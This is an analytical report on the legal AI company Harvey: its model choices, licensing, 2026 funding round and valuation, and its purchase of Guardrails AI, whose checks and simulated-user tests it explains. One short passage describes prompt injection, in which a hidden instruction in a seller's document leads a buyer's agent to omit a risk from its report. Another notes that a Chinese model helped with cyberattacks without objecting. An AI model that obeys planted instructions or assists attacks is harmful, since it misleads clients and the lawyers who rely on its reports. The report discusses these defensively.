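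Harvey's tests can't settle this because they measure whether work on fictional cases is complete and accurate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government assessment of how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. K3 was well behind the leading American models, though it helped with attacks without objecting. These results are little help in judging whether it would handle a client's documents properly.

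A more practical danger is that someone hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. In a merger, the buyer's agent reads files the seller supplied, and one of them might contain a hidden instruction to leave a risk out of the report. This can happen to American models too, so the question is which models resist it best.

CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, measured how often GLM-5.2, the base of two of Harvey's specialised models, obeyed malicious instructions placed in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI (2026) called the model's overall performance on safeguards and security mixed. Harvey would need to repeat such tests on its own versions, because further training can change how a model responds to attacks.

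Just Security published a broader argument for restricting Chinese AI. Its author, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the US State Department, says American developers test their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. This is a disadvantage for a law firm even if K3 has no hidden faults, because the firm has less evidence to show that it took reasonable care in choosing its tools.

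European firms may have the same problem. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general model takes on the original developer's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guide is whether the modification used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Tenet falls well below this, in The Next Web's view. Most of the duty to document the model would then stay with Moonshot, a Beijing company, and a European firm would have to rely on Moonshot's paperwork.

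#### The licence

Moonshot lets others download and modify K3, but the licence requires large "Model as a Service" businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). The threshold is $20 million of revenue in any 12 months, and Harvey earns far more than that.

It's less clear that Harvey runs that type of business. The newsletter Interconnected says the condition applies to companies that resell K3 as a cloud service. Harvey sells legal software that would include a modified K3, which may be different. But it also wants to let law firms build their own specialised models, which would look more like selling access to a model. Fireworks AI might need an agreement too, if it runs the model for Harvey.

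Harvey doesn't mention an agreement with Moonshot in its account of Tenet. Signing one would probably be easy, since Outlook Business reports that Moonshot already shares revenue with smaller cloud platforms. But some of what law firms pay Harvey might then go to Moonshot, a Chinese company, and some of the firms' clients might not like that.

#### The politics

The American government could also restrict the use of Chinese models, a risk that Interconnected raises for K3. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, cited Tenet as an argument against restrictions. He argued that they wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories from releasing new models but would cripple American start-ups that build on those models. He added that some companies with closed models would welcome the loss of competition. A month earlier, Sacks had called K3's rise in the rankings "concerning",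 according to Benzinga. These views are compatible, since someone can regret that the best open model is Chinese and still want American companies to use it.

Chinese state media welcomed the news. Chen (2026) writes in the Global Times article *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that developers are finding Chinese models harder to ignore despite American political pressure. Chen also quotes Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, who praised Harvey's approach but thought it "unfortunate that America is lagging behind" in developing such models.

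#### American alternatives

Hedlin's description was accurate when Harvey chose K3. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July, the day before Moonshot launched K3. In Vals AI's November ranking, Inkling completed 3.8% of LAB tasks and K3 12.9%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had also scored low in a different setup, even after Trajectory trained it.

By November the gap had closed. Inkling 2 Small completed 21.7% of tasks at $1.23 each, and Meta's Muse Spark Open completed 25.0% at $13.63. Both scored well above untrained K3 and above Tenet's 19.7% in August, though Tenet's score was on an earlier version of the test. If Harvey can download and train these models as it did K3, it no longer has to choose between quality and an American base model.

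Inkling is an American model, but Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used an older Kimi model, which is Chinese, to generate some of Inkling's early training data. A client who objects to any Chinese involvement would have to ask how a model was trained as well as who made it.

Harvey presumably chose K3 for quality rather than price, since it is one of the more expensive Chinese models. Fortune puts it at $15 per million output tokens, which is less than a third of Fable's $50 but more than three times the price of GLM-5.2 and 17 times that of DeepSeek V4.

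Since Harvey can reuse its training tasks, it could replace K3 by training a new adapter and repeating its tests. If computing again costs about $2 million, the switch would be cheap for a company of Harvey's size, and much cheaper than losing a few large law firms that refuse to use a Chinese model.

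## September 2026: the terms of the round and what the price implies

Harvey was already negotiating its next funding round when it presented Tenet. On 7 August, The Information reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $500 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Its unnamed source, who had knowledge of the fundraising, said Lightspeed was interested in leading the round. Harvey declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *Harvey Targets $15.5 Billion Valuation as Revenue Surges Past $350 Million* (2026).

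On 9 September Harvey announced almost the same deal, raising $550 million at an unchanged valuation. This brought the total from its announced rounds to about $1.7 billion, excluding the undisclosed sums from EQT, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan.

### Who bought the shares

Lightspeed led the round together with Diffusion, a new firm co-founded by Kris Fredrickson. The Next Web calls him a longtime backer of Harvey who previously invested through Coatue. Fortune's *Harvey raises $300 million at $5 billion valuation* (2025) also lists him personally among the investors in the June 2025 round. If he still owns those earlier shares, a higher price makes them worth more.

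Neither lead investor has said how much it put in, so Diffusion's share is also unclear. TBPN Digest's *Kris Fredrickson launches $175M concentrated fund with 8–10 core positions* (2025) describes Diffusion's first fund, which was less than a third the size of Harvey's round and meant for several companies. If Diffusion paid for a large part of the round, it must have had other money too.

The other two new investors were Sapphire Ventures and Whale Rock, a hedge fund that seldom buys into start-ups, according to Institutional Investor's *Whale Rock Makes Rare VC Bet on Harvey*. The September valuation is more believable than the March one because these two firms and Lightspeed came in from outside and accepted the price, while the March round had no such investors.

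Eleven existing investors joined them: Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins, Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue, Conviction, Elad Gil, Evantic, GIC, Goldman Sachs Alternatives, Verified Capital and WndrCo. Harvey's list doesn't include OpenAI's start-up fund, which was the company's first investor, or JP Morgan, which invested as recently as July. Both may have kept their existing shares without buying more.

Sebastian Duesterhoeft of Lightspeed became an observer on Harvey's board, a role that normally lets an investor attend meetings but not vote. Latham & Watkins (2026) represented Harvey in the deal. The firm is also a customer, and announced in the summer of 2025 that all its lawyers would get the software.

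### What $550 million bought

The $550 million buys about 3.5% of Harvey (0.55 / 15.5) at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion. The pre-money valuation was $14.95 billion.

The investors probably have some protection if the price was too high. Investors in rounds like this normally get preferred shares, which are paid back before ordinary shares if the company is sold for a low price. Harvey hasn't published the terms, but if they are standard, the investors could get their $550 million back even from a sale at a fraction of $15.5 billion. Employees with ordinary shares would lose most of the value their shares have at that valuation.

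Harvey and Latham & Watkins both give the valuation as $15.5 billion, while The Next Web gives $15.6 billion. No source explains the difference, but it may be rounding. The August terms imply a value of $15 billion before the new money, if Harvey raised $500 million. Raising $550 million at the same share price would bring the total to $15.55 billion, which could be rounded to either figure. At either valuation, $550 million buys about 3.5% of the company.

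### A higher price but a lower multiple

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its ARR. With ARR above $400 million, Harvey's multiple in September was at most 39. The earlier multiples are less certain because estimates of ARR differ.

The lowest estimate of Harvey's annual recurring revenue for December 2025 is $150 million, which analysts gave for November. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026) reported $190 million on 8 January, and Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026) gives $195 million for the end of the year.

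The day after the March round, *Harvey's Winston Weinberg On Anthropic, Cold Emailing Sam Altman* (Konrad, 2026) put Harvey's revenue at about $200 million. That looks low, because Harvey had reached $190 million by early January and would reach $300 million in June. Steady growth between those dates would give a little over $240 million in late March. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* calculates a revenue multiple of about 44 for that round, which implies ARR of $250 million.

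| Date | Valuation | ARR | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $8 billion | $150–195 million | 41–53 |
| March 2026 | $11 billion | $200–250 million | 44–55 |
| September 2026 | $15.5 billion | Over $400 million | At most 39 |

Between March and September, Harvey's valuation rose 41%, while its multiple of ARR fell by at least 12%, or by about 30% if Konrad's figure is right. At March's multiple of 44 times ARR, Harvey would have been worth $17.6 billion. The estimates are too rough to show whether the multiple rose or fell between December and March.

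The September multiple also looks lower than the one investors agreed to, because Harvey grew for another month before announcing the deal. The valuation was already $15.5 billion in early August, when revenue was running at about $350 million a year. Dina (2026), in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*, calculated a multiple of about 44 from those figures.

Forbes had also reported the December round early, at the end of October, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey raises $160m at $8bn valuation + launches Shared Spaces* (2025). ARR was probably still below $150 million then. If the multiple is measured when each round's terms became known, it fell from above 53 to about 44.

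Slower growth may explain some of the fall. ARR grew about 14% a month from August 2025 to January 2026, and about 10% a month from January to September. A company growing 10% a month still triples its revenue in a year, but investors generally pay less for each dollar of revenue when growth slows.

### What the growth figures count

Two revenue figures were circulating in August. Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*, which draws on a June interview with Weinberg, put ARR at about $300 million. The Information put annualised revenue at more than $350 million.

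Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A contract signed on 30 June raises ARR that day but hardly changes June's revenue, so annualised revenue doesn't reflect it until July. ARR should therefore be higher than annualised revenue at a growing company that sells only subscriptions.

Here it was lower, but the figures are almost two months apart. At 10% monthly growth, $300 million in mid-June would have become about $350 million by early August, so growth alone can explain the gap. The August figure might also include non-subscription income, such as charges for heavy use.

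People also use these terms loosely. Artificial Lawyer described the $190 million as ARR in January, while The Information calls it "annualized revenue" and Sequoia Capital's *Harvey CEO Winston Weinberg* calls it a "run rate". Someone comparing Harvey with another company would need to know which measure each company used.

If ARR rose steadily between the reported dates, Harvey earned roughly $240 million in subscription revenue in the twelve months to September. The round valued the company at about 65 times that revenue, compared with 39 times ARR. The difference comes entirely from growth during the year, so the lower multiple describes the price fairly only if customers keep the subscriptions they recently bought.

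The number of customers rose even faster than revenue, from 1,300 in March to nearly 2,000 in June and more than 3,000 in September. However, Legal Business' *Harvey hits $15.5bn valuation in largest fundraising round yet* put the number at nearly 2,500 organisations on the day of the announcement. Weinberg's higher figure may be more recent, or it may include customers of the companies Harvey bought during the year.

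Based on Konrad's revenue figure for March, Harvey's revenue per customer was about $154,000. In September it was about $133,000 if Harvey had 3,000 customers, or $160,000 if it had 2,500. If ARR in March was closer to $250 million, revenue per customer was about $190,000 then and had fallen by September with either customer count.

A fall would make sense, because Harvey had already sold to most of the largest American law firms and had to find its next customers among smaller organisations. It doesn't seem to have cut its prices to win them. Legal Business says more than 200,000 lawyers worked with Harvey by September, twice as many as in March. Revenue per lawyer was about $2,000 a year in both months based on Konrad's figure, but it fell too if ARR in March was higher than that figure.

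### What the price requires

The investors need Harvey to become worth much more than $15.5 billion. Suppose they want to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year. Harvey would have to be worth $46.5 billion in 2031. By then it would be growing more slowly, so buyers would probably pay a lower multiple. At 10 times revenue, it would need revenue of $4.65 billion. Starting from $400 million, that means growing by 63% a year for five years:

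(4.65 / 0.4)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.63

The choice of multiple makes a large difference. Sacra gives multiples for three other companies that sell to lawyers: about 4.8 for Thomson Reuters; 12.5 for Clio, which makes software for running a law firm; and about 16 for Filevine, which makes case management software.

| Revenue multiple in 2031 | Revenue needed to triple the money | Growth per year | Revenue needed to break even | Growth per year |
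|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, like Thomson Reuters | $9.7 billion | 89% | $3.2 billion | 52% |
| 10 | $4.65 billion | 63% | $1.55 billion | 31% |
| 12.5, like Clio | $3.7 billion | 56% | $1.2 billion | 25% |
| 16, like Filevine | $2.9 billion | 49% | $1.0 billion | 19% |

Thomson Reuters' revenue was growing by about 5% a year, so its multiple is low for a company that would still be expanding quickly. Filevine's revenue had grown 58% in a year, probably faster than Harvey's would be growing by 2031. A multiple of 10, between those of the two companies, is a reasonable guess.

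All these growth rates are too low, because Harvey will almost certainly issue more shares. If later rounds and shares for employees reduced the September investors' stake by 15%, Harvey would need $5.5 billion of revenue at a multiple of 10, which means growing 69% a year.

Harvey has been growing much faster than that, so it could slow down considerably and still get there. For example, revenue could double in the first year, then grow by 80%, 60%, 45% and 40% in the next four, reaching about $4.7 billion. But 40% growth in the fifth year would mean adding $1.3 billion in revenue, more than three times Harvey's ARR in September 2026.

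Harvey would need 2.3 million users to reach $4.65 billion at $2,000 per lawyer. Weinberg says there are about 10 million legal professionals worldwide, according to LawSites, so nearly one in four would have to use Harvey, compared with about one in fifty now. Many legal professionals work in small practices or in countries where $2,000 a year is a lot to pay for software. Harvey could instead charge large customers much more, which it could justify if its agents took over work that those customers now pay lawyers to do.

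Investors seem to expect this. Revenue of $4.65 billion would be over 15% of the roughly $30 billion now spent on legal technology each year, but less than half a percent of the $1 trillion spent on legal services.

### Why investors paid it

Lightspeed gives its reasons in *Helping Legal Teams Own Their Intelligence* (2026). It expects every law firm to have access to the same models, so a firm's advantage will come from what it builds on them with its own knowledge and standards. A firm that had put years of work into Harvey would find it harder to leave. Lightspeed also thinks Harvey could later sell to other professions.

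Much of this is still a plan. Harvey trained Tenet without customers' data, and its experiment with a model that remembers a firm's past work used invented files. Lightspeed also wrote that leading models complete fewer than 10% of LAB's tasks, citing this as evidence that the work is hard and that Harvey's own models are worth the investment. That figure was already out of date, since Harvey had reported 11.7% for Opus 5 in July.

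The evidence that lawyers use the product regularly is stronger. Weinberg told Sourcery that just over half of Harvey's monthly users opened it on an average day in June, up from about 36% at the start of the year.

Weinberg also said companies' in-house teams now brought in 42% of Harvey's revenue and were growing faster than law firms. This supports Duesterhoeft's argument that in-house teams are the larger opportunity, and it means Harvey depends less on firms that bill by the hour. But Anthropic and Microsoft are selling to the same teams.

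Weinberg considers the model makers Harvey's main competitors, ahead of Legora. He said Harvey wins more than 70% of its contests with rivals in Europe, where Legora is reportedly strongest. A win rate counts only the deals Harvey competed for, so it would leave out any company that chose Claude without asking Harvey for an offer.

### The sceptics and the cost of tokens

Lightspeed also cites the growth in tokens Harvey processes, from 1 trillion in January to 14.6 trillion in June, as a sign of how deeply customers use the product. But Harvey has to pay for every token. ARR grew by less than 60% over roughly the same months, so by the end Harvey was processing about nine times as many tokens for each dollar of ARR.

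Weinberg says the growth came from moving to agents that run in the cloud. An agent may read a whole data room to answer one request, so some of the increase reflects more work per request rather than more requests. The extra work can be worth paying for, but a customer who pays a fixed price per user doesn't automatically pay more for it.

Harvey's annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $300 million works out to $25 million a month. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the 13 trillion tokens Harvey uses each month would cost over 70% of that, though Harvey surely pays less.

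Traditional software companies keep 70% to 85% of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to PointOne's *Is Harvey Too Cheap?*. To keep 70%, Harvey would have had to spend no more than $7.5 million in June on models, servers and other costs of serving customers, or about 58 cents per million tokens for 13 trillion tokens. Harvey could plausibly stay within that limit by using cheap models for most of the work, but not if its agents used the leading models for everything.

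PointOne, which also sells software to law firms, argues that AI tools may cost much more to provide than customers pay, and suggests that the cost may be close to ten times the licence fee for firms with steep discounts. That can't be true of Harvey's average customer, because with ARR of $300 million it would mean costs of about $3 billion a year, far more than Harvey has ever raised.

Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Has A Growing Token Price Problem* (2026) quotes Shawn Curran, chief executive of Jylo, a legal AI company that competes with companies like Harvey, who says charging a fixed price per user is finished. Curran thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that they can set prices without much competition, and that law firms will have to spend more. He is probably right about fixed prices, because agents use such different amounts of computing that a fixed price is risky for the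 seller. His claim about weak competition has held up poorly. By November, Meta's Muse Ember was completing more LAB tasks than any OpenAI or Anthropic model in Vals AI's ranking, at 12 cents per task.

If costs did rise, law firms would pass them on to clients, openly or not, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026). Clients might then take more work in-house, and firms that cut their fees to keep that work would press their software suppliers for lower prices. Harvey sells to both law firms and their clients, so it could keep the business when work moves in-house, though perhaps at a lower price.

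Some large firms would rather not depend on a supplier. Legal Business reports that Kirkland & Ellis said in May it would invest $500 million in its own AI platform, almost as much as Harvey raised in September. Few firms could afford that, but those that can are Harvey's largest potential customers, and losing them would make it harder for Harvey to raise its revenue per lawyer.

Bain Capital Ventures' *Investing in Legora* argues that being first helps less in AI than in other software, because the first company pays to find out what works while the models are changing, and a later one can copy the result quickly. Its example is the case law model that Harvey trained and then abandoned. Bain Capital Ventures has a stake in this argument as an investor in Legora, but the example is fair. Even so, Harvey leads in revenue and has already paid for its early mistakes.

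New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey really worth $11B?* sets three conditions for the March valuation. Harvey had to grow much faster than listed legal software companies, expand beyond law firms, and defend its prices against the model makers and the legal publishers. By September it had clearly met the first condition, and in-house teams' share of revenue suggests it was meeting the second. Harvey has published nothing that shows whether it can defend its prices. Steady revenue per lawyer would be good evidence that it can, but a high renewal rate would be stronger evidence.

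### People and compute

Weinberg said the money would go to people and compute, according to Ambrogi. Harvey is hiring in product, engineering, research and sales, and plans more specialised products for contracts, litigation, deals and compliance. It will use the compute for its harness and to train the models that follow Tenet. In March, by contrast, GIC (2026) and Harvey described a plan to expand customers' agents and the teams of legal engineers who support them.

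The computing for Tenet probably cost a few million dollars at most, so training at that scale would use only a small part of the $550 million. Harvey may be planning much larger training runs. SiliconANGLE reports that Harvey wants to develop new generalist models, which could cost far more than training an adapter for another company's model.

People are probably the larger expense. Harvey had about 960 employees in June, including more than 200 lawyers. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, which is only a guess, the total would be $288 million, nearly as much as its ARR at the time. That would have left about $12 million a year for models and everything else, so Harvey would probably have been losing money. On its own, $550 million would cover less than two years of those staff costs. Weinberg also expects to buy more companies, mainly for their staff.

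Harvey disclosed neither its profit margin nor its losses, so outsiders cannot tell how long the money will last or whether each new customer helps pay for the rest of the business. At a gross margin of 75%, revenue of $4.65 billion would leave about $3.5 billion for staff, research and profit. At 40%, it would leave $1.9 billion, and a buyer in 2031 would be unlikely to pay the same multiple of revenue in both cases.

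The announcement didn't give a renewal rate either. The latest figures are for the third quarter of 2025, when Harvey reported gross revenue retention of 98% and net dollar retention of 167%. The first figure means that for every $100 customers had been paying, Harvey lost $2 to cancellations and reductions. The second also includes increases, so the same customers were paying $167. Harvey also said 77% of paid seats were in use.

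Those are excellent results. If they had continued, the customers Harvey had in March would account for more than a quarter of the revenue it added by September. But they predate Anthropic's release of its legal plugins, and many customers were probably still in their first contract.

Harvey also didn't say whether any existing shareholders sold shares. In December it arranged its first tender offer, which let some employees sell part of their shares. If some of the $550 million went to selling shareholders, Harvey would have less than that to spend. Weinberg said the round's capital is going into people and compute, which implies that the company received it but doesn't rule out a separate sale.

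## September 2026: what Guardrails AI built and why Harvey bought it

Weinberg planned to spend much of the new money on people, and Harvey gained the Guardrails AI team on the day it announced the round. Shreya Rajpal, Diego Oppenheimer, Safeer Mohiuddin and Zayd Simjee founded Guardrails AI in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*. Rajpal, the chief executive, had earlier worked on machine learning at Apple and on computer vision for self-driving cars at Drive.ai, according to MLOps Community's introduction to one of her talks.

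A guardrail is a check that runs on a model's input or output and blocks, corrects or flags anything that breaks a rule. Guardrails AI's first product was a free, open-source framework for building such checks. Harvey calls these the first open-source AI guardrails and says people download the framework more than 250,000 times a month. That shows wide interest but isn't a count of users, because one company's servers may download the same package every time they test a new version of its software.

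In August 2025 Guardrails AI introduced a second product, Snowglobe, which tests agents by having them interact with simulated users. By the time of the sale, its investors included Zetta Venture Partners, Bloomberg Beta, Pear VC, Factory and Microsoft, which now sells legal tools that compete with Harvey's.

Neither Harvey nor Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it, disclosed the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the purchase used much of the $550 million or whether Harvey paid in shares. Rajpal, Simjee and their team joined Harvey's product and engineering staff. Harvey didn't mention the other two founders, who may have left earlier.

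### Small errors over many steps

Harvey bought Guardrails AI because Harvey's own agents now work on a single task for hours or days. An agent may make a mistake early and base the rest of its work on it before anyone checks, whereas a lawyer using a chat assistant sees each answer at once and can correct it.

A small error rate per step compounds over many steps, as it does over the criteria in a LAB rubric. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without one is (1 − error rate)^steps.

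| Error rate per step | No error in 100 steps | No error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Some of Tenet's training attempts ran to more than 1,000 turns, so the last column is plausible. For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent must average no more than about one error per 1,440 steps.

Real agents do better than this because many errors are harmless and agents can notice and fix some of the others. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open the right one. But if it mistakes an old draft of a contract for the signed version, everything it later writes about that contract may be wrong, even if it makes no other mistakes.

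If a check after each step catches four out of five errors, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 82%. Over 1,000 steps, that chance is still only about 14%, so checking helps a great deal but doesn't make a very long task safe.

The check can also stop the agent when nothing is wrong. If it does this at 1% of correct steps, a task of 1,000 steps will have about ten needless interruptions. A lawyer who has to deal with all of them may decide that doing the work without the agent would have been quicker.

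### How the framework works

In the Guardrails framework, a validator checks one property of a text, such as whether it contains personal data. A guard combines several validators to check what goes into a model (an input guard) or what comes out (an output guard), according to Guardrails AI's introduction to the code. Developers can write their own validators or use ready-made ones from Guardrails Hub.

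Some validators are a few lines of ordinary code. One compares text with a pattern, for example to check that a telephone number has the right number of digits. It runs almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same text. Other validators use a language model to check things like whether a source supports a sentence. These can assess meaning, but they can also make the same kinds of mistakes as the model they are checking.

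When a text fails, the validator returns an error message and sometimes a corrected version. The developer chooses in advance what happens next. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates this with a toy validator that deletes two swear words, so that "damn you!" becomes "you!".

This validator searches for the letters anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. In a legal memo, it would turn "damnum absque injuria", a Latin phrase for a loss that the law doesn't compensate, into "um absque injuria". The validator is only a toy example, but more serious rules can fail in the same way on text that their author didn't anticipate.

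### What happens to a bad citation

Suppose a law firm wants its agent's memo on the Crestview purchase to cite only documents in the client's file. A developer can write a validator that receives the names of all nineteen documents, finds each citation in the draft and checks it against the list. If the agent always writes citations in the same form, ordinary code can do this.

The draft cites section 9.3 of a "Master Supply Agreement" to support the claim that a supplier may cancel its contract after a change of control, but no file has that name. The validator fails the draft and returns a message identifying the citation it couldn't find. The guard logs the failure and takes the action the developer chose.

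| Action | What happens to the memo | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The model receives the error message and writes the memo again | It may cite a real document that doesn't support the point |
| Fix | The software deletes the sentence | The memo may lose a true warning |
| Filter | If the output is a table, the software removes only the bad entry | The lawyer may not notice the gap |
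| Refrain | The software returns nothing | The lawyer has no memo |
| Exception | The guard raises an error and the surrounding program decides what to do | Somebody has to plan for each kind of error |
| Log only | The memo goes out unchanged | The lawyer sees the bad citation but perhaps not the log |

A developer can also combine two of these, so that the software tries a fix, checks the result and prompts the model again only if the result still fails. Some validators can't offer a fix, but Guardrails AI says the one for personal data can replace a name or an email address with a placeholder.

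The developer can have the model retry a limited number of times, but a new draft can pass with an irrelevant citation. If the second draft cites Crestview's lease, for example, the citation passes because the lease is in the file, even if it has nothing to do with the supplier. The firm needs a second validator that compares each sentence with the passage it cites. Guardrails AI's ProvenanceLLM uses a model to make that comparison and can delete the sentences the model classifies as invented.

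Deleting sentences with false citations is risky in legal work. The supplier may have the right to cancel even if the agent got the contract's title wrong. Without the sentence, the memo contains no false citation and passes every check, but the partner never learns that the supplier might cancel.

Stopping is safer, and Guardrails AI recommends something close to it. Its *Error and Remediation* advises developers to switch to exceptions as their programs become more complex, so that the program can respond differently to each failed check. A legal agent could then return a wrong file name to the model, refer an unsupported claim to a lawyer, and halt the whole task if a document came from behind an ethical wall.

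Exceptions also work when a model's answer appears on the screen word by word. Retries and fixes don't, presumably because a lawyer may already have read the sentence the software would change. This matters for chat but hardly at all for a memo that arrives in one piece.

### How accurate the checks are

In February 2025, Guardrails AI published the *AI Guardrails Index*, which compared more than 20 guardrail tools across six kinds of risk, including leaks of personal data and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The comparison most relevant to legal work covers tools that detect hallucinations, and it ranks the company's own tool first.

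| Tool | Developer | Score | Delay, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceLLM | Guardrails AI | 0.77 | 4.27 |
| MiniCheck | Bespoke Labs | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detect Groundedness | Microsoft | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination Evaluation Model | Vectara | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Grounded Generation | Google | 0.50 | Not given |

Guardrails AI labels the delays as milliseconds, but seconds are much more likely, because a tool that has to call a language model can hardly respond in four milliseconds. A four-second wait would annoy someone using a chatbot, but it would matter less for a legal agent that takes half an hour over a task, especially if the agent can run several checks at once.

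The score is harder to interpret because the company doesn't say alongside the results what the score measures. If it is the share of test samples that a tool judged correctly, the lead over MiniCheck is too small to show which tool is better. The company lists 693 samples, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the two tools are 1.5 points apart. MiniCheck was also six times faster.

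All 693 samples fall into categories of error, such as a wrong name or a wrong circumstance. The company lists no category for correct statements and doesn't publish, with these results, how often the tool flags correct statements by mistake. Most sentences in a decent memo are true, so a firm needs that rate to judge how useful the tool would be.

If a memo has 100 sentences, five of them invented, a tool that catches 77% of invented sentences would flag about four of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of true sentences, which is only a guess, it would flag nine or ten of those too. A lawyer could check the flagged sentences in a few minutes, but software that deleted them all would do more harm than good.

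These results are also nearly two years old. ProvenanceLLM relies on a language model, so it has probably improved as language models have. Harvey's customers would need accuracy figures for the checks in its own agents, but Harvey gave none when it announced the purchase.

### Testing an agent on simulated users

A guard works while the agent is running, whereas Snowglobe is for finding faults before the agent reaches customers. Guardrails AI's *Introducing Snowglobe* (2025) says most developers test an agent on 50 to 100 hand-picked examples, which take a long time to write and mostly cover requests the developers expected.

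The idea came from self-driving cars. Before its launch, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 20 billion in simulation, according to the company. The simulated miles let engineers test the software in dangerous situations that a car might not encounter on the road for years.

To use Snowglobe, a developer connects an agent, describes its purpose, and chooses how many conversations to run and what to measure. Snowglobe then creates personas, each with its own goals, personality and behaviour. Each persona talks with the agent over many turns and remembers what has happened so far. A judge labels the results, and Snowglobe generates more conversations with the kinds of personas that caused the most problems, according to Guardrails AI's documentation.

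Most of these personas are ordinary people, rather than attackers, who are vague, change their minds or misunderstand what the agent can do. For a law firm, one might be an associate who is advising a buyer and innocently asks for everything the firm has on a rival bidder. If other lawyers at the firm represent that bidder, the agent should refuse, and it should still refuse when the associate rephrases the request five messages later.

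This kind of test suits Snowglobe because the developer knows the right answer in advance and a judge can easily check whether the agent gave it. Developers can save the conversations and run them again on each new version. That would be useful to Harvey, which regularly changes both its models and its harness, because either change could bring back an old fault.

A test with more conversations can rule out lower failure rates. If a test of n random conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 conversations and 0.03% for 10,000. At a firm whose lawyers send 1,000 requests a week, a 3% limit would allow up to 30 failures a week, and a 0.03% limit would allow at most about one every three weeks.

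But this calculation works only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. Snowglobe generates its conversations with a language model, so the test will miss any request the model never produces, even if lawyers make it every day. Snowglobe also deliberately concentrates on difficult personas, which helps find faults but makes it hard to estimate how often real users will encounter them.

Rajpal says the hard part of releasing AI is knowing how it behaves on "inputs nobody thought to test". Simulation can reduce the number of those inputs, but it was easier to do for cars than it is for legal work. A simulated car follows well-understood physics and anyone can see when it crashes, while a missing clause in a memo is hard to spot.

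Guardrails AI also designed Snowglobe for chatbots, where most of the variety comes from users. Harvey's agent may get one short request and then spend hours reading documents, which is where most of the surprises are. Snowglobe's personas would therefore need data rooms to go with them, and Harvey has experience making those from building LAB. Combining the personas with data rooms could produce better tests than either company had before, though Harvey hasn't published any results.

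### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a good reason to want such checks. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where someone relied on material that an AI model had invented. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

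The total more than tripled in eleven months, but the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 in the fourth quarter, on pace for about 200. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Some of the decline will probably disappear as he finds more cases. The 712 cases from December and the 1,390 from 2026 add up to 2,102, so he seems to have added over 200 older cases during the year. Even so, the fall from the first quarter to the third is notable because many more lawyers were using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of summer associates in which the share using AI for their work rose from 80% to 96% in a year.

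Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, considering how many documents people file. But he generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so his count misses every error that nobody noticed. It also misses errors in memos and contracts that never go to court, and such documents make up much of what Harvey's customers produce.

The database is weak evidence about Harvey. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and just over 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material were most often using chatbots. A large firm with specialised software and several layers of review should make fewer of these errors.

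Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, had such review and still filed invented material. In April 2026 it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell then sent the court a three-page list of around three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some were passages that don't appear in the real cases the motion cited. Others were clerical errors that the firm said were unrelated to AI.

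The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked who had finished them. It had a separate policy for reviewing citations. Andrew Dietderich, a co-head of its restructuring group, told the judge in a letter that the lawyers hadn't followed the AI policy and that the review hadn't caught the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes much of the letter, which didn't name the AI tool.

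Software could have caught many of these errors. A program can find an invented quotation just by searching the cited decision for the quoted words, and it does this as reliably before an urgent deadline as at any other time. But if a lawyer at a firm that uses Harvey writes a motion in another company's chatbot, Harvey's guards won't check it unless the firm runs every finished document through them.

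### Tests of legal AI products

The court cases don't show how often specialised legal products make mistakes, because nobody knows how many correct documents the tools generated. To measure the error rate, someone has to ask the products questions and check the answers.

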